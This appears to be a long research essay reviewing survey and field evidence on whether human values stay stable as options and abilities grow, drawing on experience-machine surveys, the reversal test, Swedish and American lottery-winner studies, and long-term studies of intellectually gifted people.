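Felipe De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, suspected that people refuse to enter an experience machine mainly because they prefer the life they already have. He told students to imagine that they had been living in a machine all along. In the wording that McConnell Center's *A response to experience machine* (2022) quotes, the operators apologize for connecting the wrong person and offer a choice between staying, with no memory of the conversation, and going back to real life.

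De Brigard varied the description of real life outside the machine and gave each version to 24 students. When real life meant being in a maximum-security prison, 21 chose to stay in the machine. When it meant being a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, half chose to stay. When students were told only that real life was nothing like the life they knew, 59 percent chose to stay.

The prison result shows little, since almost anyone would avoid prison. The Monaco result is more surprising, because leaving meant a life that was both real and more pleasant. But that result comes from only 12 of 24 students, and in a sample that small, chance could easily shift the figure by 20 percentage points either way.

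De Brigard's explanation was status quo bias, the tendency to prefer an option because it is the present state of affairs. The economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser named the bias in 1988. In one of their experiments, people who imagined inheriting money chose an investment more often if the question said that much of the money was already in it. De Brigard argued that the same bias explains why people won't enter Nozick's machine, and that their refusal is therefore no evidence that they value contact with reality.

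A preference for staying put is a bias only if there is no good reason for it. The philosopher Basil Smith thinks De Brigard's students had a good reason to stay, since in the scenario everyone they had ever loved was in the machine. A woman who learns that her brother of thirty years is a simulation, and still won't leave him, may be acting on loyalty rather than inertia. When Smith put a similar question to a more varied group of people in two countries, and stressed that leaving would mean starting their lives afresh, 71 percent chose to stay.

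### Choosing for a stranger

De Brigard never asked his students about Nozick's original machine, so he couldn't measure how much difference the reversal made. Dan Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, included the original in a survey of first-year philosophy and marketing classes in August 2012. Each survey contained one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 students who read Nozick's, 66 (about 84 percent) refused to enter the machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused gave reasons that ignored the terms of the scenario, such as a worry that the machine might break down.

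Weijers then tried to remove these distractions. In his final scenario, a stranger called Boris finds out that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for good, and he won't remember choosing. The student has to say which choice would be best for Boris, ignoring the effects on everyone else.

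About 55 percent of roughly eighty students chose the machine for Boris, a stranger with a history both inside and outside it, compared with 16 percent who would enter Nozick's machine themselves. In the conference slides *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) breaks the increase into steps. Removing distractions accounted for about 16 percentage points, choosing for a stranger added 12, and giving the stranger that history added another 12.

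Weijers can't show that a majority favours the machine, because with about eighty students the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 66 percent. An earlier version, given to 124 students in Wellington in 2011, produced a slightly larger figure of 60 percent, but in that version people in the machine still made autonomous decisions, while in the later one they only felt as if they did. Boris's history removes the status quo, but it also includes a rather joyless real life, which gives students a good reason to recommend the machine.

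### How much reality is worth

Richard Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objects that Weijers's results don't support hedonism. Someone could care about reality and still think Boris should give it up for so much more pleasure. Rowland therefore rewrote the case so that both lives would be equally happy, and put it to 81 people recruited online. This time 73 chose real life for Boris. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

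The survey didn't let people say that the two lives were equally good, although only one of the 73 volunteered that it made no difference. People also gave up nothing by choosing reality. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lorenzo Buscicchi points out that even someone who is 99 percent sure that only pleasure matters should choose the real life here, in case he is wrong. Rowland's result is therefore good evidence that people give reality some weight, but it doesn't show how much.

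A person with stable values could give different answers to these questions. Suppose a woman rates each life from 0 to 10 for how pleasant it would be, then adds 4 points if it is real. The ratings below are invented.

| The choice | Machine | Real life | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's machine or her own life | 9 | 6 + 4 = 10 | Real life |
| The machine or reality for Boris | 9 | 4 + 4 = 8 | Machine |
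| The machine or prison | 6 | 0 + 4 = 4 | Machine |
| The machine or Monaco | 6 | 8 + 4 = 12 | Real life |
| Two equally pleasant lives | 6 | 6 + 4 = 10 | Real life |

The shift from 16 to 55 percent doesn't prove that people have no settled view, because a respondent with a settled view could change her answer when the lives on offer change.

However, the table can't explain why half of De Brigard's students turned down Monaco. They must have been attached to people in the machine, afraid of change, or biased towards the status quo. The table also doesn't explain why people recommend the machine to strangers more readily than they would enter it themselves. Perhaps they know they care about reality but don't want to assume that a stranger does.

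### Other people and familiar technology

Much of the resistance to the machine seems to depend on having real friends and relatives outside it. In 2018 Weijers described a private machine, in which people would meet only simulated people, to 140 Americans, and 42 percent thought that accepting a place would be best for them. He told another 101 that their family and friends had all gone into machines of their own and could never be contacted again, and 68 percent of this group would accept. The share who refused was 58 percent in the first group and 32 percent in the second, so nearly half of the first group's refusals probably depended on these relationships.

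Weijers told both groups to ignore the effects on their families. Perhaps participants couldn't, or they wanted the company of people they loved. He also found that people who had recently felt depressed were more likely to accept, but he tested many traits without correcting for the number of comparisons, so the link may be a coincidence.

Philosophers testing hedonism usually treat concern for others as a distraction, because hedonism is only about what is good for the person choosing. Guido Löhr, who surveyed philosophers and laypeople in 2018, counted answers such as "I cannot ignore my husband and son" as failures to imagine the case properly. By his count, 46 percent of the philosophers who chose reality and 39 percent of the laypeople failed in some way to imagine it properly. But people who mention their husband and son are applying an existing loyalty to a situation that Nozick designed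 to make it irrelevant, which is some evidence that the loyalty generalizes.

Löhr also found that the philosophers answered different versions of the question inconsistently, and were only slightly more consistent than laypeople. Years of practice with thought experiments apparently hadn't given them a firm view. This is a little discouraging for anyone who expects better reasoning to settle such questions, though philosophical training is very different from a large gain in intelligence.

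People's answers also depend on the technology. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven reported in 2018 that 29 percent of their participants would enter an experience machine, but 53 percent would take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences. Buscicchi objects that these are different choices, because the pill changes how a person feels, perhaps as amphetamines do, but leaves her in the real world with her real friends. On that reading, many people object more to losing contact with reality than to unearned pleasure. Alternatively, a pill may seem less frightening because people take pills every day. If so, people might accept a strange new option simply because it comes in a familiar form.

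In a 2021 study at a Chinese university, K. Inglis described a machine that produces a constant high like heroin's, with no virtual world, and asked whether it would be a good future if every sentient being were connected to one. Only 5.3 percent said yes. Few of these participants would have agreed with the utilitarian in Slate Star Codex's example, who would fill the universe with creatures in a drugged ecstasy. But the figure can't be compared with the Western ones, because the question was so different. Participants may have found the machine boring or disgusting, or may have objected to connecting everyone, including those who didn't want it.

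### The reversal test

People may also reject enhancement itself out of status quo bias. In 2006, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to check for this, called the reversal test, using intelligence as their main example. Suppose a man opposes a safe treatment that would raise everyone's IQ by 15 points because he thinks the results would be bad overall. The test is to ask him whether lowering everyone's IQ by 15 points would be good. He will almost certainly say no, so he must think the present average is better than either alternative. It would be a remarkable coincidence if humanity had ended up at exactly the best level, so he needs to explain why it has. If he can't, Bostrom and Ord suspect status quo bias.

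He might answer that human intelligence is already at an evolutionary optimum. Natural selection may have raised it until the drawbacks of any further gain outweighed the benefits. For example, large heads make childbirth dangerous, and the brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. Bostrom and Ord reply that these drawbacks have changed because modern people have caesarean sections and plenty of food. Selection also favoured traits that helped people leave descendants, and those traits don't necessarily help people live well.

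He might instead point to the disruption of the transition. Schools and jobs suit people as they are now, and parents might struggle to bring up children who can outwit them. This could justify leaving things alone even if a higher level would be better in itself. But the disruption comes mostly at the start, while the benefits could last for centuries, so it would have to be very large to outweigh them.

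To test this answer, Bostrom and Ord add a second scenario. A poison gets into the water supply and threatens to lower everyone's intelligence. Doctors offset it with a treatment that permanently raises intelligence by the same amount. Years later the poison clears by itself, and people are about to become cleverer than ever. Should the government put new poison in the water to prevent this? If the man says no, he has accepted a transition to higher intelligence, so he can't be objecting to the transition itself.

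A pessimist about values can also answer that human values suit roughly human abilities. This is a weak objection to a gain of 15 IQ points. About 16 percent of people, over a billion, already have an IQ of 115 or more, and their values aren't noticeably strange. Raising everyone at once would still change society in ways we can't learn from their lives. But the objection applies fully at 7 standard deviations above the mean, because no one has lived with that level of ability. The pessimist can therefore pass the reversal test by welcoming a small increase and opposing a huge one. The test detects an unexplained attachment to the present level, but it can't show that a large change is safe.

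### Whether people have settled values about such options

Small changes in wording shifted people's answers a good deal in these surveys, which suggests that their views about the experience machine are not firm, although some of the changes also altered what was at stake. Even in Weijers's version, though, about 45 percent of participants chose reality for Boris despite a large loss of pleasure, and almost all of Rowland's participants chose it when that meant giving up nothing.

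The survey results therefore suggest that people still care about reality in this strange case, but that most have no settled idea of how much pleasure they would give up for it. De Brigard is probably right that status quo bias inflates the number of refusals, but that is no reason to think it is their only cause. Enhanced people might likewise keep their familiar values but find that those values don't settle the choices they face.

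Their answers might then depend on who described the options and which one was the default. Status quo bias makes people slow to accept a strange new life, which protects them if that life is bad. But once they are used to it, the same bias makes them slow to leave, so a company selling experience machines would presumably start with a free trial. The bias would also protect values that had drifted as much as the values a person started with.

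A survey can't show what people would do if the machine were real. Smith argues that respondents can't put themselves in the state of mind of someone making such an important decision. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Buscicchi counts this distance from a real decision as an advantage, because people judge more rationally when they are less emotional. The distance may help in finding out what is valuable, but it doesn't help in predicting behaviour.

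In one experiment on moral choices, people could keep money for themselves by letting another person receive electric shocks. *What we say and what we do* reports that they kept more when the money and the shocks were real than when they only imagined the choice. A machine that offers bliss may likewise be easier to refuse in a survey than in reality. But a real tank full of electrodes might also frighten away people who had answered "yes", so surveys could either underestimate or overestimate how many people would use the machine.

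De Brigard (2025) points out in *Reality Doesn't Matter* that people find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. But they meet real people there and can log out whenever they like, so we can't infer from their choices who would enter a private machine for life.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which people spent money on a truth that nobody would ever discover. The AEA RCT Registry (2023) describes what appears to be its design. A man called Alex wants two economics books with genuine handwritten notes from their authors, not fake ones, but he will never be able to tell which he has received. Other participants decide whether to give him the genuine books or the fakes plus a cash bonus of up to $50.

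Gonzalo Arrieta Zefferino, in *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, reports that 42 percent of participants treated a person's welfare as independent of what the person believes. Another 29 percent cared about both belief and reality, and 22 percent cared about belief alone. So about seven in ten gave some weight to facts the person would never know. This supports Nozick's idea that people care about more than experience, but the money at stake was someone else's, and that person could lose at most $50.

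## What lottery winners do with sudden wealth

Lottery wins really happen, so researchers can study actual winners instead of asking people to imagine a hypothetical situation. If human values hold steady only while people have few options, winners' values should show some change.

Comparing rich people with poor people wouldn't show whether wealth changes values. In *Why do the rich oppose redistribution?*, Cohn, Jessen and colleagues (2019) had Americans make choices that affected other people's pay. Those in the top 5 percent by income and assets redistributed less to low-paid workers than other Americans did. Wealth may have made them less willing to redistribute, but people who don't mind inequality may also be more likely to get rich, or may have inherited both the money and the attitude.

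A lottery avoids this problem as long as researchers compare players who had the same chance of winning. Someone who buys fifty tickets a month is more likely to win than someone who buys one, and the two probably differ in other ways too. If two people each buy fifty tickets, only luck determines which of them wins.

Most research on lottery winners comes from economists, who usually want to know how people would respond to a tax or a basic income. The Becker Friedman Institute describes windfalls as a way to isolate the effect of wealth while other influences on behaviour, including preferences, stay fixed. A study of values can't assume that preferences stay fixed, because that is what it is trying to find out. A winner who cuts her hours may always have wanted to work less and can now afford to, or she may have stopped caring about her job. Pay records can't distinguish between these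 explanations, so the most useful studies for this question also survey winners' attitudes.

### Twenty-two winners in Illinois

In 1978 Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman published the most famous study of lottery winners, which is also one of the smallest. They compared 22 major winners of the Illinois State Lottery with 22 people from the same areas. The winners were not significantly happier than the others, and they didn't expect to be happier in future. Many readers concluded that people soon get used to almost any good fortune.

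Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, explain why the result is uncertain. Brickman's team found its comparison group in phone books, so some of those people may never have bought a ticket. The sample was also too small to estimate precisely the effect of the prizes, which averaged $1.18 million in 2011 dollars. Lindqvist and colleagues convert the result to a gain in happiness of 0.014 standard deviations for each $100,000 won, with a standard error of 0.025. For the average prize, the gain is about 0.17 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from a loss of 0.41 to a gain of 0.74. The data are therefore about as consistent with winners being noticeably less happy than their neighbours as with winners being much happier.

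Several later studies reported that money improved winners' mental health. Their samples were larger than those of earlier studies, but the average prize was under $10,000, so they could detect an effect only if it was implausibly large.

### Satisfaction years later

Lindqvist and colleagues studied Swedish lotteries in which they could identify players who had the same chances of winning. In Triss, a scratch-card lottery, some tickets send the player to a television show to scratch a second ticket. That ticket pays either a lump sum of $7,000 to $700,000 after tax or a monthly income for 10 to 50 years. The researchers compared people who drew the same type of prize in the same year under the same rules. In Kombi, a subscription lottery that raises money for the Social Democratic Party, they matched each big winner with four players of the same sex and age who had bought the same number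 of tickets that month but won no large prize.

In 2016 Sweden's statistics agency sent these people a questionnaire that didn't mention lotteries. Replies came from 3,362 people, 69 percent of the sample, 5 to 22 years after the draws. Each $100,000 won had raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The effect showed no sign of fading, and most of it seemed to come from people feeling better about their finances. The estimated effects on happiness and mental health were less than half as large, and the true effects could easily be zero.

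Ten years after winning, lottery winners are on average slightly more satisfied, which suggests that new options don't often lead people into regrets like the minister's. It is much weaker evidence that winners' values stayed the same, because the lawyer who forgot about the tenants would also report being satisfied.

Winners don't usually squander the money either. Earlier work on the same Swedish players found that they spent it slowly and put a substantial share into safe investments. After ten years, about a fifth of a typical prize still showed up in official wealth records, which don't count cars, paintings or most home improvements. Lindqvist and colleagues also cite a 1987 American study that found no lavish spending sprees. Most winners apparently lived much as they had before, in somewhat more comfort.

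### Work and health

Many people say they would keep working if they won the lottery. They normally get paid for working, so they can't easily tell how much they care about the work and how much about the money. A prize partly separates the two by giving them money without the job.

Swedish lottery winners mostly kept working. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) found that winners' earnings fell modestly right after the win and stayed lower, by similar amounts for men and women and for people with more and less education. In the year after a $100,000 prize, earnings fell by an average of roughly $1,200, or 3 to 4 percent of a typical player's earnings. The researchers' model implies that a 20-year-old who wins $100,000 will earn about $17,000 less over the rest of her life, while a 60-year-old will earn about $4,000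 less.

American winners cut their earnings more than Swedish winners did. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth and Unearned Income* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) matched winners to tax records and found that an extra dollar of unearned income cut a household's earnings by about 50 cents. The household also paid 10 cents less tax on its earnings, so it had 60 cents more to spend. The Swedish figures come from a model of a whole lifetime and the American ones from income in a given period, so the real difference between the countries may be smaller.

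Both results show that people use part of a windfall to buy free time, which is a familiar thing to want. They don't show that people love their work, because a prize of $100,000 provides only about $6,000 a year for twenty years, which is too little to retire on at thirty.

Cesarini and colleagues found that winners cut their earnings more than their spouses did, and that married winners keep most of the money for themselves. That is a little surprising if you expect married couples to pool their money. Many couples probably divided things this way before the win, so the finding doesn't show that money made the winners selfish.

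*Association Between Lottery Prize Size and Self-reported Health Habits* (Östling, Cesarini and Lindqvist, 2020), which used the same survey, found no link between the size of a prize and how healthily people lived years later. This counts against a simple version of the Doritos story, in which people indulge old cravings further whenever they can afford to. But Doritos are cheap, so most of these people could already buy as many as they liked before they won.

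### Crime

Money might corrupt people, as power is said to. The guess that money makes people behave better is at least as common, because poor people go to prison far more often than rich ones. In the United States, men in the bottom tenth of incomes are 60 times as likely as men in the top tenth to receive a prison sentence within five years, and in Sweden they are 20 times as likely.

*Does Wealth Inhibit Criminal Behavior?* (Cesarini, Isen and colleagues, 2025) matched lottery records from both countries to court and prison records and found no detectable effect of wealth on crime in either direction. In Sweden, 3.77 percent of adult players were convicted of a crime within seven years, and each $100,000 won raised that figure by an estimated 0.19 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The results were similar across types of crime. Winners were no less likely to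 become suspects, so better lawyers don't seem to be hiding a fall in crime. Winners' children were about as likely to break the law as other players' children.

The researchers mainly wanted to know whether money prevents crime, and they can rule out a fall of more than 0.11 points per $100,000. A pessimist about values would worry about a rise, and the study can't rule out an increase of nearly half a point, or about an eighth of the usual rate, because the interval extends about as far above the estimate as below it. Convictions also miss most of the behavior the proverb is about, since people can bully their staff and neglect their mothers without breaking any law.

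### Politics and moral values

Political attitudes come closer to values, though a view about a tax is often only a judgment about what works.

Doherty, Gerber and Green (2006) interviewed 342 people who had won a lottery in an eastern American state between 1983 and 2000. People with bigger prizes were more hostile to estate taxes and marginally more hostile to redistribution, but their broader views about inequality and the role of government hardly differed. According to a passage that Econlib quotes, the estimates for three of four general questions about inequality pointed the opposite way from what the researchers expected.

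In 2014, Nattavudh Powdthavee and Andrew Oswald reported that lottery winners tend to move towards right-wing parties and become less egalitarian. They used a British survey that interviews the same people every year, which let them compare winners' politics before and after the win. HuffPost quotes their conclusion that "the larger the win, the more people tilt to the right." The effect was strongest among men.

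The before-and-after comparison is an advantage, but the size of the effect is hard to believe. In *Pocketbook Politics*, Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues (2024) calculate that it is orders of magnitude larger than the ordinary difference in politics between richer and poorer people. If so, a modest prize would move someone further right than a lifetime of wealth does. The British survey also didn't record which lottery people had played. If someone who starts buying more tickets is also changing in other ways, researchers using the survey would attribute the change in her politics to the win. According to HuffPost, Erik Peterson checked the voter files of 1,900 American winners instead of asking them questions, and found a shift to the right only among people who had not previously registered with a party.

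Brännlund and colleagues asked the Swedish players more questions in the same 2016 survey, and published their main hypotheses and methods beforehand. In one set, adapted from the World Values Survey, they asked whether various kinds of behaviour are morally defensible. An earlier theory predicted that newly rich people would buy more things they had once thought immoral, and then relax their moral views to match.

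| | Outcome | Effect of each $100,000 won, in SD | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly moved | Laxer moral views | 0.005 | −0.02 to 0.03 |
| | Opposition to redistribution | −0.001 | −0.03 to 0.03 |
| | Trust in other people | −0.008 | −0.04 to 0.02 |
| Moved a little, if at all | Placing oneself on the political right | 0.022 | −0.01 to 0.05 |
| | Belief that hard work brings success | −0.028 | −0.06 to 0.01 |
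| Moved with self-interest | Opposition to taxes on wealth, property and inheritance | 0.044 | 0.01 to 0.08 |

The evidence did not support the theory about moral views. Winners also did not come to believe that success comes from hard work, though that would have been a comfortable belief for a rich person. If anything, they gave a little more credit to luck, which had made them rich.

The only clear change concerned taxes that would cost the winners money. Sweden abolished its wealth and inheritance taxes in the 2000s, but politicians still discuss bringing them back. Under the old rules, someone who won $100,000 would pay up to about $800 a year in wealth tax. Even supporters of the left were affected. Among Kombi players, whose tickets help fund the Social Democrats, the estimated effect was about twice as large, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison and it is barely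 statistically significant.

A Kombi winner might still want a more equal society but come to think a wealth tax is a bad way to get one. She may have learned something, because people who have never owned much have little reason to think about how such a tax works. Or she may have reasoned her way to the view that suits her. Before winning, she would probably have suspected the second explanation, and the survey can't rule it out. Either way, she seems to have kept her concern for equality, but she no longer supports a policy that would promote it at her expense. An enhanced person who changed in the same way might sincerely share everyone else's ideals but oppose any rule that limited her in particular.

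The hostility also seems to shrink as winners spend the money. The estimated effect is 0.108 standard deviations for someone who has just won and falls with each year since the draw, though the decline could be due to chance. A simple model in which hostility depends on how much taxable wealth a person still has fits the data well. That would mean winners are responding to their current interests rather than changing permanently in character. This is reassuring for lottery winners, whose money eventually runs out, but an enhanced person's advantages would probably last for life.

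Winners didn't become more likely to seek power either. Each $100,000 reduced their chance of standing for election by an estimated 0.064 percentage points, from an average of 2.1 percent, which is not distinguishable from zero. Their turnout in national elections didn't change. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that some enhanced people might try to seize control, but here at least, a moderate increase in means didn't create that ambition. In Sweden, though, candidates need a party's nomination, which they can't buy.

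The survey also helps to interpret the behaviour of rich Americans. Among Swedes who won little or nothing, people with an extra $10,000 of annual income were 0.062 SD more opposed to redistribution. An equivalent amount of lottery money had an effect of −0.002 SD, and the difference is probably not due to chance. Most of the gap between rich and poor in attitudes to redistribution therefore seems to come from something other than having money, perhaps family background or the character of people who set out to earn a lot. Years of competing for a fortune could also change someone in a way that winning a lottery can't. This matters for enhanced people because they would have to use their abilities to get rich.

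### How large the prizes are

The Swedish lotteries include many small prizes, but most of the useful information comes from prizes between $100,000 and $800,000. The median household in the survey had an after-tax income of $47,000 a year before the draw, so a $400,000 prize equals about eight and a half years of household income. Spread over twenty years, that prize provides about $24,000 a year, roughly the difference in take-home pay between a Swedish nurse and a Swedish doctor.

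A $400,000 prize is a lot of money, but it doesn't give the winner unfamiliar options. A nurse who can suddenly live like a doctor can look at how thousands of doctors already live, and banks, tax offices and relatives are used to dealing with people who come into that much. The prize adds 29 percent to the roughly $1.37 million the household could expect to earn in the players' remaining years. Even the largest prize in the survey, around $1.6 million, equals 33 years of income and would leave the winner far poorer than many living people.

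The results can't be extrapolated much further. On moral views, for example, the data are consistent with no effect, but also with a relaxation of 0.034 SD per $100,000, or about 0.14 SD for a $400,000 prize. If the true effect were that large and grew linearly with the money, a billion-dollar prize would shift the winner's moral views by more than 300 SD, which is absurd. If it instead grew with the logarithm of her lifetime resources, so that each doubling had the same effect, the shift would be about 3.5 SD, and she would be morally unrecognizable. If there were no effect, her views wouldn't change. The survey can't distinguish these three possibilities within the range of prizes that Swedes win.

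A lottery winner gains many more options, but hardly any are unfamiliar in the way the experience machine is. She can buy a house, a boat or a year off work, and people formed their views about houses and boats long ago. A billion dollars also differs from $400,000 in quantity, but nobody knows how to put the ability to run a thousand copies of your own mind on the same scale, and no amount of money buys it today.

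### What the averages can hide

A lottery winner also still lives among people who didn't win. Her colleagues expect her to be polite, her sister still calls, and the police will arrest her if she hits someone. Even if kindness depends partly on needing other people, an extra $24,000 a year leaves her needing them about as much as before. Her values may stay steady in large part because of the values of the people around her.

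Lottery players are not a random sample of people. The Swedish players were slightly less likely than other Swedes of the same age and sex to have gone to college (26 percent versus 30), more likely to have been born in Sweden, and slightly more left-leaning. These differences are small and seem unlikely to make somebody's values unusually stable. The country matters more, because Sweden has a generous welfare state, so a prize there changes a poor person's life less than it might in Brazil or India.

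The Swedish survey asked about attitudes only once, years after the draw. It can still estimate the average effect because prizes were random, so people who won little show what the big winners would probably have thought without the money. But an average can hide value drift in individuals. If half the big winners became kinder by 0.3 standard deviations and the other half became crueller by the same amount, the average wouldn't change. The spread of their answers would grow by only about 4 percent, and chance could easily hide a change that small among the 662 people in the survey who won more than $100,000.

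Brännlund and colleagues checked whether the effects differed by sex, age, income and type of prize, and found little beyond a stronger shift to the right among winners who had earned more before winning. This rules out large opposite changes between those groups, but not between, for example, generous and mean people, because nobody had recorded who was generous before the draw. A lottery company could test for such differences cheaply by surveying new subscribers about what they care about and waiting for some of them to win.

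## What exceptionally gifted people value and choose over a lifetime

Winning a lottery makes people richer but not more intelligent, so researchers who want to see how ability affects values can instead follow people who have always been much more intelligent than those around them. If high intelligence tends to make people cold, or indifferent to what most people love, some sign of this should appear in the most intelligent one in a hundred, and it should be stronger in the most intelligent one in ten thousand.

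### A college entrance exam at twelve

The best evidence comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley started at Johns Hopkins University in 1971 and which Vanderbilt University now runs. Stanley invited children of about twelve who had done very well on school tests to take the SAT, an exam American students normally take at about seventeen. Many bright twelve-year-olds get nearly everything right on a test for their own age, but the SAT can still show differences in their ability. The study soon added children with verbal talent, and its five groups include more than 6,000 people.

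*Top 1 in 10,000* (Lubinski, Webb and colleagues, 2001) described the most able group, 253 boys and 67 girls who had all scored at least 700 out of 800 on the math half of the SAT or 630 on the verbal half before they turned 13. At 23, 56 percent had a doctorate or planned to get one, compared with about 1 percent of the general population. One had proposed a voting system for South Africa's new constitution, and another had turned Pink Floyd's *The Wall* into a multimedia rock opera.

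The paper estimates the group's average IQ at 186, which is almost certainly too high. On the scale it uses, 186 is 5.4 SD above the mean, and on a normal curve only about one person in 26 million scores that high. The estimate treats the spread of SAT scores among the children who took the exam as the spread of ability in the whole population. But those children came from roughly the top 3 percent, a group whose ability varies only about a third as much as the general population's. A rarity of one in 10,000 corresponds to about 3.7 SD, or an IQ of 156. Even that figure applies to only one kind of reasoning, since many of the children who qualified in mathematics had much less unusual verbal scores.

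### Friends, family and work

At 23, these people wanted fairly ordinary things. They rated strong friendships, finding the right person to marry, success at work and time for hobbies as important or extremely important. They rated having children and having lots of money lower, and being a community leader lower still.

The researchers surveyed them again in 2017 and 2018, when they were about fifty. The researchers had already asked the same questions of two groups recruited in the 1970s. *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (2014) describes the careers of those two groups. One open-ended question was about what made life worth living.

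| Ability | People surveyed | Named family: men | Named family: women | Named work: men | Named work: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 1,159 | 60 percent | 69 percent | 12 percent | 14 percent |
| Top 1 in 200 | 491 | 60 percent | 66 percent | 20 percent | 18 percent |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 334 | 68 percent | 75 percent | 18 percent | 25 percent |

Family came first at every ability level by a wide margin, and the most able group named it most often. The first and last groups were born about ten years apart, so the small differences between groups may have nothing to do with ability. The survey included nobody of average ability, so it can show whether answers change within the top 1 percent but not whether the top 1 percent differ from everyone else.

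These people said family mattered most, and they also gave it a lot of time. By their own estimates, men in the cleverest group had spent about 48 hours a week on work and 34 on family and home over the previous fifteen years, while women had spent about 44 and 41.

The survey also tested generosity by letting respondents keep a $20 gift card or give the money to a scholarship fund for talented children from poor families. About 70 percent gave it away. This is real behaviour, but $20 is very little to a group with a median income above $100,000, and the money went to children rather like their younger selves.

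The clearest differences in values were between men and women. In the two groups from the 1970s, men had worked about 51 hours a week and women about 40. When the researchers asked how much they would work in their ideal job, 30 percent of the women and 7 percent of the men were unwilling to work even 40 hours. Men cared more about a high income and making an impact, while women cared more about community and close relationships and felt more strongly that nobody should go without life's necessities. Both gave similar weight to improving the human condition.

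The cleverest group showed much the same pattern. The priorities of men and women in that group seem to differ in roughly the way they do among people in general.

Men were also more inclined than women to agree that society should invest in them because their ideas are better than most people's. Many of these men probably do have better ideas than most people, which would make it harder to convince them when one of their ideas is bad.

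### Values at thirteen and thirty-three

A record of people's earlier values is better evidence of whether their values lasted than how satisfied they are later. The fifty-year-olds were very satisfied with their lives, but so was the lawyer who had forgotten about the tenants.

In *A 20-Year Stability Analysis of the Study of Values*, Lubinski, Schmidt and Benbow (1996) followed 203 people in the top 1 percent of ability. They completed a questionnaire called the Study of Values at 13 and again twenty years later, weighing six kinds of interest against each other: theoretical, economic, political, aesthetic, social and religious. The researchers examined whether each person's own order of priorities had lasted, and whether people had kept their places relative to one another. One can last without the other. If everyone in a class becomes less religious by the same amount, the most devout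 pupil is still the most devout, but religion may have dropped from first to fourth among her priorities.

The children's values at thirteen, such as a preference for theory over money, evidently did have lasting effects. Among 677 gifted adolescents, scores on the same questionnaire helped predict what kind of degree each would earn over the next ten years, even after allowing for SAT scores.

The questionnaire would miss some kinds of drift, though. Because the six scores must add up to a fixed total, someone who came to care half as much about everything would get the same scores as before. It also has no scale for honesty or cruelty, the traits that would matter most in an enhanced person.

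Ordinary events such as becoming a parent can also change gifted people's priorities. Ferriman, Lubinski and Benbow (2009), in *Work Preferences, Life Values, and Personal Views of Top Math/Science Graduate Students*, followed 275 men and 255 women from age 25 to 35. Some differences between the sexes in what they wanted from work grew during that time. These differences grew more among parents than among people without children, seemingly because mothers' priorities changed.

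A gifted woman who wanted to run a laboratory at 25 may, after becoming a mother, want to be home by four at 35. This may or may not be value drift, because many women expect motherhood to change them and choose it anyway, while some are surprised by how much it does. Either way, her intelligence didn't keep her priorities fixed, and it probably didn't cause the change.

### Loneliness

In 1921 the Stanford psychologist Lewis Terman began recruiting about 1,500 children with IQs of around 140 or more, and he and his successors followed them for the rest of their lives. His sample included few poor children and almost no non-white ones. He also wrote letters of recommendation for many of his subjects, according to the Templeton Foundation's *Gifts that keep on giving*, so their careers partly reflect his help.

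Lewis Terman's mainly verbal test also missed Luis Alvarez and William Shockley, who both went on to win Nobel Prizes in physics. Shockley, who helped invent the transistor, later proposed paying people with low IQs to be sterilised. We can't infer anything about averages from one man, but his case shows that a person can be brilliant enough to do Nobel-winning physics and still have values that most people find repugnant.

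Few of Terman's children were at the very top of the range. Leta Hollingworth, a psychologist in New York, studied twelve children with IQs above 180. Her scores used the older definition of IQ, mental age divided by actual age, so they don't convert neatly into standard deviations. Many of the twelve had trouble finding friends, because children their own age couldn't follow their games and older children didn't want them around. Hollingworth thought that IQs from about 125 to 155 were the easiest to live with.

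Miraca Gross followed 60 Australians with IQs of 160 or more. Those whose schools moved them up several years mostly made close friends. Many of those who stayed with their own age group were lonely, and some still found friendship difficult as adults.

The American study's results are more encouraging. Of the 320 children in its most able group, 95 percent had moved through school faster in some way, and about half had skipped a grade. On average, they thought this had not affected their social lives and had helped them accept themselves. Vanderbilt University's *Study Of Mathematically Precocious Youth* also reports a later finding that acceleration did not harm gifted children's well-being in the long term. But Lubinski and colleagues acknowledge that a group without these opportunities might not have done as well.

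Loneliness matters here because children learn much of their kindness from friends, and isolation seems to get worse as the gap in ability widens. A school can help a child at 3.7 SD by putting her in a class with sixteen-year-olds. A child at 7 SD, the level Benson-Tilsen has in mind, might run out of classes to move up to by age ten, and her only real peers would be other engineered children.

### Intelligence and character in the wider population

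Researchers can study far more people if they don't limit themselves to prodigies. In 2022 Jeromy Anglim and colleagues combined studies of personality and intelligence covering about 160,000 people. Intelligence correlated at 0.20 with openness, a liking for new ideas and experiences, and at −0.09 with neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious or low. The correlations with the other main traits, which include agreeableness and conscientiousness, were even weaker. IQ is therefore almost useless for predicting how kind or reliable someone is.

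If the link with openness continued in a straight line, people at 7 SD would average 1.4 SD above the mean in openness. They would typically be unusually curious and unconventional, but about 8 percent of people today are at least that open.

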